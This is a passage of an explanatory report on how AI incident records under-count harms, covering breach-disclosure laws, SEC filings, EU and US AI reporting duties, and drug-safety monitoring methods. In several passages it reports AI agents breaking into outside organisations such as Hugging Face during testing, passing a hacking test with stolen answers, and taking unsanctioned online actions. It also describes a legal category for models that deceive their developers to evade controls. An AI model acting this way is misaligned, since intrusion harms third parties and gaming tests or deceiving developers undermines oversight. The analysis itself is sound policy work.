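"Well-defended" best describes the victims who can show harm when the harm leaves traces on their own systems but changes nothing they would notice in daily work. The main examples are copied files and stolen credentials. When an agent harms its own user, "technically skilled" is a more accurate term, since the user may not need a security team to see what happened.

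"Well-resourced" is a better term for victims of wrongful arrest, as long as it includes other people's resources. Williams left jail with no phone and no money, but the ACLU later supported her, and the Miami figures exist because a newspaper spent six months requesting police records. Showing that an AI system caused a refusal of credit, a job or benefits also takes resources, but a lawyer for one applicant may not be enough. Someone has to collect many decisions, and most people who are refused will never know anyone who is doing that.

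The word "newsworthy" fits deepfakes of famous people and deaths linked to chatbots. Somebody usually knows about these harms already, and press interest strongly influences which of them reach a database.

These differences affect which remedies can work. Better monitoring at small clinics would get more intrusions recorded, but it would not help the people arrested in Miami, who needed the police to disclose their searches. Colorado law has required such disclosure since 2022, and records that police in Arvada gave The Washington Post show that they have disclosed every search.

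## What disclosure laws bring out and what they leave hidden

Colorado's disclosure law can work because the police always know when they have run a facial recognition search. But an organisation that holds personal data may not know that an intruder has copied it, and most security breach laws require the organisation to act only once it knows.

### How a duty to notify works

Under a typical breach notification law, an organisation that discovers a breach assesses how serious it is, for example whether it is likely to harm the people whose data leaked. If the breach is serious enough, the organisation must notify a regulator, the people affected or both by a deadline counted from the discovery. The regulator may then publish the notice.

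The disclosure period for the freight company in the earlier example starts on the night of the intrusion, while the clinic's starts two months later, when the patient complains. The clinic's period might never have started if she hadn't complained.

Much of the bias would remain even if every organisation complied with such a law. In the worked example, well-defended organisations noticed 16 of their 20 harms and poorly defended ones noticed 60 of their 600. If all of them reported every harm they noticed and a regulator published every report, the record would grow from 28 cases to 76. Well-defended organisations' share of recorded cases would fall from 36% to 21%, but they suffered only 3% of the harms.

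A duty to report may even discourage organisations from looking for breaches. Suppose notifying customers of a breach costs a firm $50,000, and the firm has a 6% chance of a breach each year and would notice 10% of breaches. On average, it will spend $300 a year on notices. If it buys monitoring that cuts the chance of a breach to 4% but raises detection to 80%, the average rises to $1,600. The duty in effect adds $1,300 a year to the price of monitoring. Many firms will buy it anyway, because catching intruders early may well be worth more than that.

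AI developers can face the same incentive. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider a law under which a company must report only what its risk assessments find. If the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by doing them badly or not at all.

### The presumption of a breach in US health care

The US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) partly address both problems. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so an organisation can't always escape the duty to disclose by not looking. But a regulator can argue that the organisation should have found the breach sooner only if someone eventually finds it.

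HIPAA also presumes a breach when someone obtains or views unencrypted patient data without permission, unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data were compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors: how sensitive the data are, who received them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Where the law presumes that an intrusion is a reportable breach, logs can spare a victim from having to notify anyone. Suppose an intruder gets into a large American hospital and a poorly defended American clinic, and both find out. The hospital's logs may show that the intruder opened only a list of appointment times, so it may not have to notify anyone. The clinic no longer has its logs, so it cannot rebut the presumption and must notify its patients within 60 days. Among intrusions that victims notice,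 the presumption therefore pushes the record towards poorly defended victims, against the usual tilt towards well-defended ones. Under a law that requires notice only when there is evidence of harm, the clinic could have said that it had no such evidence.

The US health department publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people, and the clinic probably has more patients than that. But the list describes such cases only as hacking and has no category for AI, so the clinic's leak would still be missing from AI incident databases.

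### Attacks that listed companies kept quiet

Publicly traded companies have an extra reason to stay silent about attacks, because bad news can lower the share price. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that American firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with about 0.7% for disclosed attacks. The researchers conclude that managers tend to disclose minor attacks and withhold severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. By then the share price has presumably already fallen somewhat, so confirming the attack lowers it less.

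The gap between 3.6% and 0.7% probably overstates the difference in severity, because investors may be punishing the concealment as well as the attack, and outsiders are more likely to discover a severe attack than a trivial one. Still, the finding is consistent with the Italian survey, in which the largest firms seemed the most inclined to conceal attacks. It suggests that concealment offsets some of the advantage that well-defended victims have in detection, though nobody can tell how much without knowing how many withheld attacks were never discovered.

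In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule to make disclosure of cyber incidents faster and more consistent. A company must report a material incident within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must decide "without unreasonable delay".

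Some of the first companies to use Item 1.05 reported incidents that they did not consider material. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion that began in late November 2023 and went undetected for seven weeks. That month Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed one that began in May 2023, which it learned of in December. Both companies said the incident had not had a material impact on their operations. Both are large technology companies, so the delays also show that good monitoring doesn't guarantee quick detection.

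In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to report others under a different item. The number of Item 1.05 filings could therefore fall after that date even if the number of attacks did not.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A leak that would ruin the clinic might be too small for Microsoft to report, and the clinic has no shareholders to inform.

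### AI harms in corporate filings

In their filings, listed companies must also describe the material risks they face, including risks from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings reveal the harms that AI systems cause. They merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a list of 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They then used language models to sort the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types.

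For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In 50% of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both times, and in 5.2% only afterwards. The test is lenient, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure of any incident of that type. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases.

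Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of risk that neither of Alphabet's filings mentioned.

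Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose the harms that could cost them money. A system failure can lead to lawsuits and recalls, while harm spread across the public rarely gives anyone a legal claim. They observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't rule out that companies faced costs they didn't disclose. The gap also appears within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so differences in how much companies disclose don't fully explain it.

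Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the new text is often vague. When a company disclosed a risk and later had an incident of that type, 88% of the relevant passages stayed the same or changed without adding anything about the risk.

The study can't measure how many AI harms are missing from the public record, because it starts from incidents in the databases. But it suggests that corporate filings would add few of them. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

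### AI reporting duties in December 2026

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken into someone else's systems. The main reporting duties come from the European Union and a few American states.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; not public |
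| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident with a likely causal link to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | National authorities; not public |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; confidential |
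| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect at the start of 2027.

Article 73 probably has little effect yet. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or lending. A recent amendment delayed the rules in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, for many of these systems until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

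When Article 73 applies, tracing a harm to an AI system will matter as much as detecting the harm. According to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A lender that never compares its refusals across districts will not establish such a link.

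All four duties fall on the companies that supply AI, not the victims. This should help victims like the clinic, because the developer may have a log of the intrusion. But it helps only if the developer notices the intrusion and the incident meets a strict definition.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. A leak of patient files might qualify under the last category, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

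California's definition is narrower. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, according to Arnold and Llerena, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Amendments to the bill had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls. An agent that copied the clinic's files would fit none of the first three categories, and would fit the fourth only if it had also deceived its developer in this way.

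It is also unclear how many companies California's law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

None of the four duties requires the developer to tell the victim, though HIPAA requires organisations to notify affected patients. After OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare statistics site, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

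Victims can report to California themselves. The Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal open to both developers and the public. Someone who uses it must already suspect that an AI system was involved, and the clinic's manager has no reason to suspect that.

### How the laws handled the Hugging Face intrusion

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is a useful test of these laws, because the victim noticed it, the developer confirmed it and both published accounts. If a law does not clearly cover this case, it is unlikely to cover an intrusion that a small firm never noticed.

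OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. One of the two models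 involved was unreleased, and in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover it.

OpenAI did not treat every case the same way. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, which outside researchers had discovered. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company.

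California officials decided that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

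Only the fourth category could have applied, and Arnold and Llerena show how hard it is to satisfy. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They think the first two conditions are arguable, because the agents used stolen answers to pass a hacking test, and nobody had designed that test to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

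Their broader objection is that a company often can't tell whether these conditions hold until it has investigated. Reports are supposed to give the government that information, so it makes little sense to require a report only when the company already knows. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law.

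Legal duties explain little of what the public knows about the intrusion. Hugging Face and OpenAI published their accounts voluntarily, and even if SB 53 had applied, the report would have been confidential. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but an AIID volunteer reading the news would not see them.

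### Should developers report near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending developers' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that their models cause during training, testing or internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Governments would try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. The brief also recommends rules on identifying agents and preserving data, and follow-up to check that developers fix the failures.

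The change covering internal use seems the easiest to justify. The intrusions at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's four victims all happened during testing, and companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The reports would come from the developer's own records, so they would include victims who hadn't noticed the intrusion.

Near misses are harder to cover because there could be so many. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions online in 19 of 122 runs. If every such action counted as a near miss, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could have to send the government tens of thousands of reports. A law could instead require reports only of credible threats to an identifiable outside organisation, but someone would still have to read the transcripts to identify them.

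Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the work of reporting. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, so requiring reports of more incidents need not add much work. A company could send a simple notice at first and a full report after it has dealt with the incident. It could also report less urgent cases periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form. An early notice would have suited the Australian case, in which OpenAI delayed reporting because it wanted to finish its investigation.

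A wider duty might still produce defensive reports that protect the company but tell the reader little. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies whose filings warned investors about cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to add such warnings regardless of their exposure. Similarly, companies that fear penalties for omissions might send an AI regulator many trivial cases.

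### Investigations and safe harbours

Independent investigators are harder to satisfy with vague text. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood Research investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first warning in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. A mandatory investigation could cover what the company knew and when. Investigators could also find out what monitoring each victim had, which developers have not published.

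The argument for safe harbours is that disclosure can harm the company that makes it. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September following the Hugging Face attack and later subpoenaed OpenAI. He might have done so even if Hugging Face had been the only source of information about the attack, but another developer could still conclude that silence is safer. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

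If the law shields companies that report incidents, people who were harmed may lose a way to hold those companies responsible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two aims. A narrow safe harbour could protect the report while leaving victims free to sue over the conduct it describes. The EU offers weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says only that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

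Aviation shows that reporting can become nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others contribute. The agency also runs eight voluntary programmes for groups ranging from pilots to airport staff, so an incident that one group misses may still be reported by another. But bird strikes often leave a dent or a carcass, while copied files are much harder to notice, so the extra reporters for AI intrusions would have to include people who can see the developer's logs.

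More complete reporting would correct the public record only if governments published some of what they learned. California's annual summary could state how many victims noticed the harm themselves and how many had monitoring, without naming anyone. But if a year has only three or four incidents, readers may be able to guess who the victims were, so the state might have to combine several years of figures before publishing them.

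## How drug safety monitoring works with mostly missing reports

Drug regulators hear about only a small share of side effects, compared with the nine in ten bird strikes reported to aviation regulators. Drug regulators have worked with incomplete records since the 1960s, and some of their methods can find dangerous drugs even when most reports are missing.

### Who reports a side effect

Clinical trials involve thousands of people, often too few to reveal a rare reaction. Once a drug is on sale, regulators therefore rely on *spontaneous reporting*, in which anyone who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can tell the regulator. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected more than 1.3 million of these reports since 1963, according to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In the first nine months of 2025, health professionals sent 48% of the reports, companies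 30%, and patients, parents and carers 22%, writes Cave in *Pharmacists are on the frontline of medicines safety*.

According to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, a person reporting to the scheme doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction, and "only a suspicion is needed". The agency wants reports of all serious suspected reactions to established medicines, and of mild ones too if the medicine is new and under extra monitoring, which is marked by a black triangle on the leaflet. The scheme also covers medical devices, including AI software, according to MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme*.

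The AIID requires more than suspicion. If it accepted reports based on suspicion, it would include more victims who have no logs, but not the clinic in the earlier example, where nobody suspected an AI system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept reports about drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026, FDA launched a single platform to replace FAERS and several other databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. Patients and health professionals report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that receives a report must normally pass it on to FDA, according to the agency's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*.

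Neither system has a denominator. A set of 500 reports doesn't show how many people took the drug, or how many others had the same reaction but didn't report it. The FDA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. Analysts can get prescription counts from other sources, but dividing reports by prescriptions gives only the harm rate multiplied by the probability q that a harm is recorded, the same product that AI incident databases give.

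### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions researchers found by intensive searching with the reports that reached a regulator or regional centre. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

The researchers looked for reactions themselves, so the 94% can include reactions that no doctor recognised as well as those that doctors recognised but didn't report. The figure therefore comes closer to measuring q than crime surveys do, because surveys count only harms that victims noticed. It still leaves out reactions that the intensive search missed.

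If 94% of reactions go unreported, about one in 17 reaches the regulator. But the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, which corresponds to multipliers between about 6 and 50, so it would be a mistake to multiply every count of reports by 17.

Most drug reactions go unreported, even when they are serious. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious reactions. Across nineteen studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, such as a known type of organ damage, the median was 85%.

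Other work has found even wider variation. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared 20 types of reaction and found that the ratio of Yellow Cards to hospital admissions ranged from 0% to 130%. A ratio above 100% suggests that the hospital records were also incomplete.

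Some of the variation in reporting depends on who is treating the patient. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated the group's 2009 review, which found that underreporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Drug reactions, like intrusions, are more likely to be recorded if someone nearby knows what to look for.

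### Why reports missed the heart attacks from Vioxx

Doctors suspect a drug most readily when the illness is rare and striking. If a healthy young man's skin starts to detach a week after he begins a new tablet, his doctor will ask about the tablet. A few such reports can raise the alarm, because the condition hardly ever occurs otherwise. Even the 4% of Canadian cases that were reported amounted to about 27 reports.

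Extra cases of a common illness are much harder to notice. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 elderly patients have a heart attack each year, and that a painkiller raises this to 30. A doctor with 50 such patients on the drug will see an average of 1.5 heart attacks a year instead of one. She has no reason to suspect the painkiller, and no patient can show that his heart attack was one of the extra ones. Similarly, an applicant refused by a lender's faulty model cannot show that the fault caused the refusal.

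This happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

Two randomised trials exposed rofecoxib's heart risk. The FDA received the results of the first, VIGOR, in June 2000. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. It found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004.

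Spontaneous reports contributed little. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues reviewed VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. They found that the first report attributing a heart attack to rofecoxib arrived in the last quarter of 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning a year later, just after the drug was withdrawn.

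VigiBase eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only once the risk was public. The heart attacks would be expected to date from before the withdrawal, since patients stopped taking the drug in 2004, but the number of reports jumped in 2006 and 2008, two and four years later. Patadia and colleagues attribute the surge to publicity and wonder whether lawyers encouraged some of it, but they did not test this.

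Other databases may have done better. In France, where doctors must report serious reactions, reports of heart attacks and other clotting events that occurred by the end of 2001 show an association with rofecoxib. But some of those reports arrived as late as 2006, so it is unclear how much of the association anyone could have seen at the time.

### Comparing proportions instead of counts

Since regulators can't turn reports into rates, they often compare the mix of reactions that people report for different drugs. The usual measure is the *reporting odds ratio*. These figures are invented:

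| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 10 | b = 90 |
| All other drugs | c = 50 | d = 1,350 |

The ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), which here is (10/90)/(50/1,350) = 3. Relative to other reactions, people report liver injury three times as often for drug X as for other drugs. A ratio well above 1 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

The ratio can be right even when most reports are missing. Suppose the ten reports come from 200 actual cases, and doctors report 5% of cases, whatever the drug or reaction. The ratio among actual cases is then also 3. Now suppose doctors report reactions to drug X at twice the usual rate because it is new, and liver injuries at four times the usual rate because they are serious. They will then report 40% of the liver injuries from drug X (5% × 2 × 4).

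| | Actual cases | Reports at 5% throughout | Reports with extra attention to drug X and to liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X, liver injury | 200 | 10 | 80 |
| Drug X, other reactions | 1,800 | 90 | 180 |
| Other drugs, liver injury | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Other drugs, other reactions | 27,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Odds ratio | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The counts in the last column are badly distorted, since drug X's liver injuries have risen eightfold, but the ratio hasn't moved. If q is the share of cases that doctors report in each cell of the table, then

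reporting odds ratio = true odds ratio × (q for a ÷ q for b) ÷ (q for c ÷ q for d).

Extra attention to drug X multiplies the q for a and the q for b equally, and extra attention to liver injury multiplies the q for a and the q for c equally, so both effects cancel out of the ratio. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) proved this in general. The ratio is biased only when doctors report a particular pairing of drug and reaction more or less readily than you would expect from the drug and the reaction separately.

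Hair loss is one example. Patients and doctors accept it as a side effect of chemotherapy and rarely report it. They report it relatively often with terbinafine, an antifungal that many people take for unsightly nails. This difference in reporting depends on the combination of drug and side effect, so it doesn't cancel out when drugs are compared.

Even with perfect reporting, the ratio describes only the mix of reactions. A drug that doubled the rate of every reaction would have a ratio of 1 for each one. The patients' illness can also raise a ratio. In 9,822 Dutch reports on patients over 50, diuretics had a ratio of 1.58 for signs of heart failure, a condition doctors prescribe them to treat. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore warns against using the ratios to claim causation or to rank drugs by risk.

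### How publicity creates a false signal

Suppose drug Y has no effect on the heart. People who take it have 40 heart attacks and 1,960 other reportable medical events, while people on other drugs have 600 heart attacks and 29,400 other events. Heart attacks make up 2% of the events in both groups, so the true odds ratio is 1. If doctors report 5% of each kind of event in both groups, the regulator receives 2 heart attack reports and 98 other reports for drug Y, and 30 heart attack reports and 1,470 other reports for the other drugs. The odds ratio is still 1.

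Then a television programme suggests that drug Y causes heart attacks, and doctors and patients start to report half of the heart attacks among its users. These reports rise from 2 to 20, while the other three numbers stay the same. The ratio is now (20/98)/(30/1,470) = 10, although the drug does not harm the heart.

Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. After patients in New Zealand switched to a generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, reports of adverse reactions rose from 6 a month before any media coverage to an average of 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. This increase would not affect a reporting odds ratio if reports of every type of reaction rose by the same proportion, but it would if viewers mostly reported the symptoms they had heard about on television.

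Lawsuits can distort a ratio even more. Lawyers file some of the reports FDA receives, and *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured their influence in 20.7 million reports. Tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug, has been the subject of mass litigation over bone and kidney injuries. Its ratio for osteonecrosis (bone death) outside the jaw was 157.9, and lawyers had filed 84.5% of those cases. In reports from health professionals alone, the ratio fell to 6.3, close to the 6.2 in Canadian data and the 10.5 in Japanese data.

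Comparing different kinds of reporter is a useful check on the effect of publicity, and an analyst could try it with AI incidents by separating lawsuits from developers' own disclosures. The comparison can't remove every bias, since publicity on television can also influence health professionals. A ratio of 6 still doesn't show that the drug causes bone death.

### Applying the ratio to AI incidents

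An analyst could replace drugs with AI systems and reactions with types of harm. She could then check whether invented legal citations make up a larger share of the entries for one chatbot than for others. Journalists may write more about every failure of a famous chatbot, and invented citations may be easy to find for every chatbot because judges describe them in public rulings. Both biases cancel in this comparison, but it would fail if the press had taken a special interest in that one chatbot's citations.

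Unequal detection by victims can make the comparison misleading even without any publicity. Suppose two AI agents cause the same harms, but agent A's customers are well-defended organisations and agent B's are small firms without monitoring. All customers notice when a payment goes to the wrong account, and 30% of those cases become public for both agents. Data leaks, as in the earlier worked example, have a 50% chance of being recorded for agent A and a 3% chance for agent B.

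| | Data leaks | Payments to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, actual cases | 200 | 400 |
| Agent A, recorded cases | 100 | 120 |
| Agent B, actual cases | 200 | 400 |
| Agent B, recorded cases | 6 | 120 |

The true odds ratio is 1, but the ratio in the record is (100/120)/(6/120), or about 17. Agent A seems to have a serious problem with leaks because its customers can find them. Monitoring makes leaks more likely to be recorded but not misdirected payments, so the bias is specific to the combination of agent and harm, and the ratio can't remove it.

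This comparison could still be valid if the analyst counted only harms that victims notice without monitoring, or compared the agents among similar customers. Among well-defended customers alone, each agent's leaks would have a 50% chance of being recorded, and the ratio would return to 1. Van der Heijden and colleagues similarly calculate separate ratios for men and women, finding 12.4 and 10.0 for diclofenac, a painkiller, and severe allergic reactions. Neither figure is affected if women generally report more than men. For AI incidents, the analyst would need to know what monitoring each victim had, which public accounts seldom include.

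A bias that affects one pairing can also cancel when two settings are compared, if it is equally strong in both. In the Dutch reports, the ratio for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 among patients who were not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who were. Doctors may report that pairing too often or too seldom, but if the painkillers don't change how readily they report it, the association is about 2.4 times as strong in the second group. Similarly, an analyst might ask whether agent A's association with leaks has grown since last year, but she would have to assume that its customers have not become better at noticing leaks.

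The small number of records is another obstacle. The AIID has about 1,600 entries. If an analyst divided them among 20 systems and 20 types of harm, each combination would have four entries on average, and a single well-publicised case could change a ratio considerably.

### Searching health records for harm

Drug safety monitoring addresses these problems mainly through active surveillance, which means searching records kept for other reasons instead of waiting for reports. The FDA created its Sentinel system for this purpose in 2008. By 2016 it covered medical and pharmacy data on 178 million health plan members, according to Patadia and colleagues. Such records show who received a drug and who later went to hospital, so an analyst can compare heart attack rates among users and non-users even if no doctor suspected the drug. They also supply the denominator that spontaneous reports lack,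 which is the number of people who received the drug.

Patadia and colleagues tested what this would have achieved for rofecoxib, using European databases that covered 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the records showed a heart attack rate 4.5 times as high during rofecoxib use as at other times. That was about four years before the warning in VigiBase, though waiting six months to a year for the data would have shortened the lead. VIGOR's results were already out by then, so the records would not have been the first warning. But they might have settled the argument over VIGOR, because the comparison didn't involve naproxen.

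The early figure of 4.5 is uncertain. It rested on at most 49 heart attacks, and it fell to about 2 in later years as data accumulated. The method also did not correct for differences between rofecoxib users and other people, and the joint diseases that such painkillers treat are associated with heart disease.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in British general practice records. They studied 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. One analysis compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, which removes the effect of anything about the patient that stays constant. This analysis detected the harm within two years of the drug's launch. A second analysis, which compared these patients with similar users who had had no such event, took three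 years. Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second. Researchers can therefore detect a harm early from health records and still be very uncertain about its size.

A cruder search needs no individual prescription records. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that American hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, and that they rose and fell with prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow this pattern. Two trends can coincide for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of individual patients, but the data existed whether or not anyone suspected the drug.

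Active surveillance works best for events that bring people to hospital. It can miss milder reactions that doctors don't record consistently. Researchers can find some unreported harms by reading a sample of hospital charts.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A developer's log, like a health record, exists whether or not anyone suspects harm. But a health record can show both a patient's prescription and their heart attack. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the developer's log shows what the agent did, but most of the evidence of the damage is on the victim's computers, and usually nobody links the two.

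Exposure is also much easier to count for drugs. Patadia and colleagues calculated that patients in their databases took rofecoxib for a total of 5,562 person-years in 2000. AI companies publish some figures on how many people use their products, but the victim of an intrusion need not use any of them.

Rofecoxib was also the same chemical in 2004 as in 1999, so each year's data added to the evidence about one product. AI systems change much faster. For example, ChatGPT's failure rate on self-harm conversations dropped sharply within about two months. A method that needs two years of data would mix many versions, and the version responsible might no longer be in use by the time the method produced a warning.

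Patients and their doctors also generally know which drugs the patient takes, but the target of an intrusion may not know that an AI agent was involved.

The most important difference for the claim about well-defended victims is that side effects are noticeable even when nobody connects them to the drug. A patient with a heart attack goes to hospital, and the hospital records it even if everyone blames his age. Copying files causes no such event, so a later search of the clinic's records would have found nothing to count.

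## Estimating unrecorded harm by sampling

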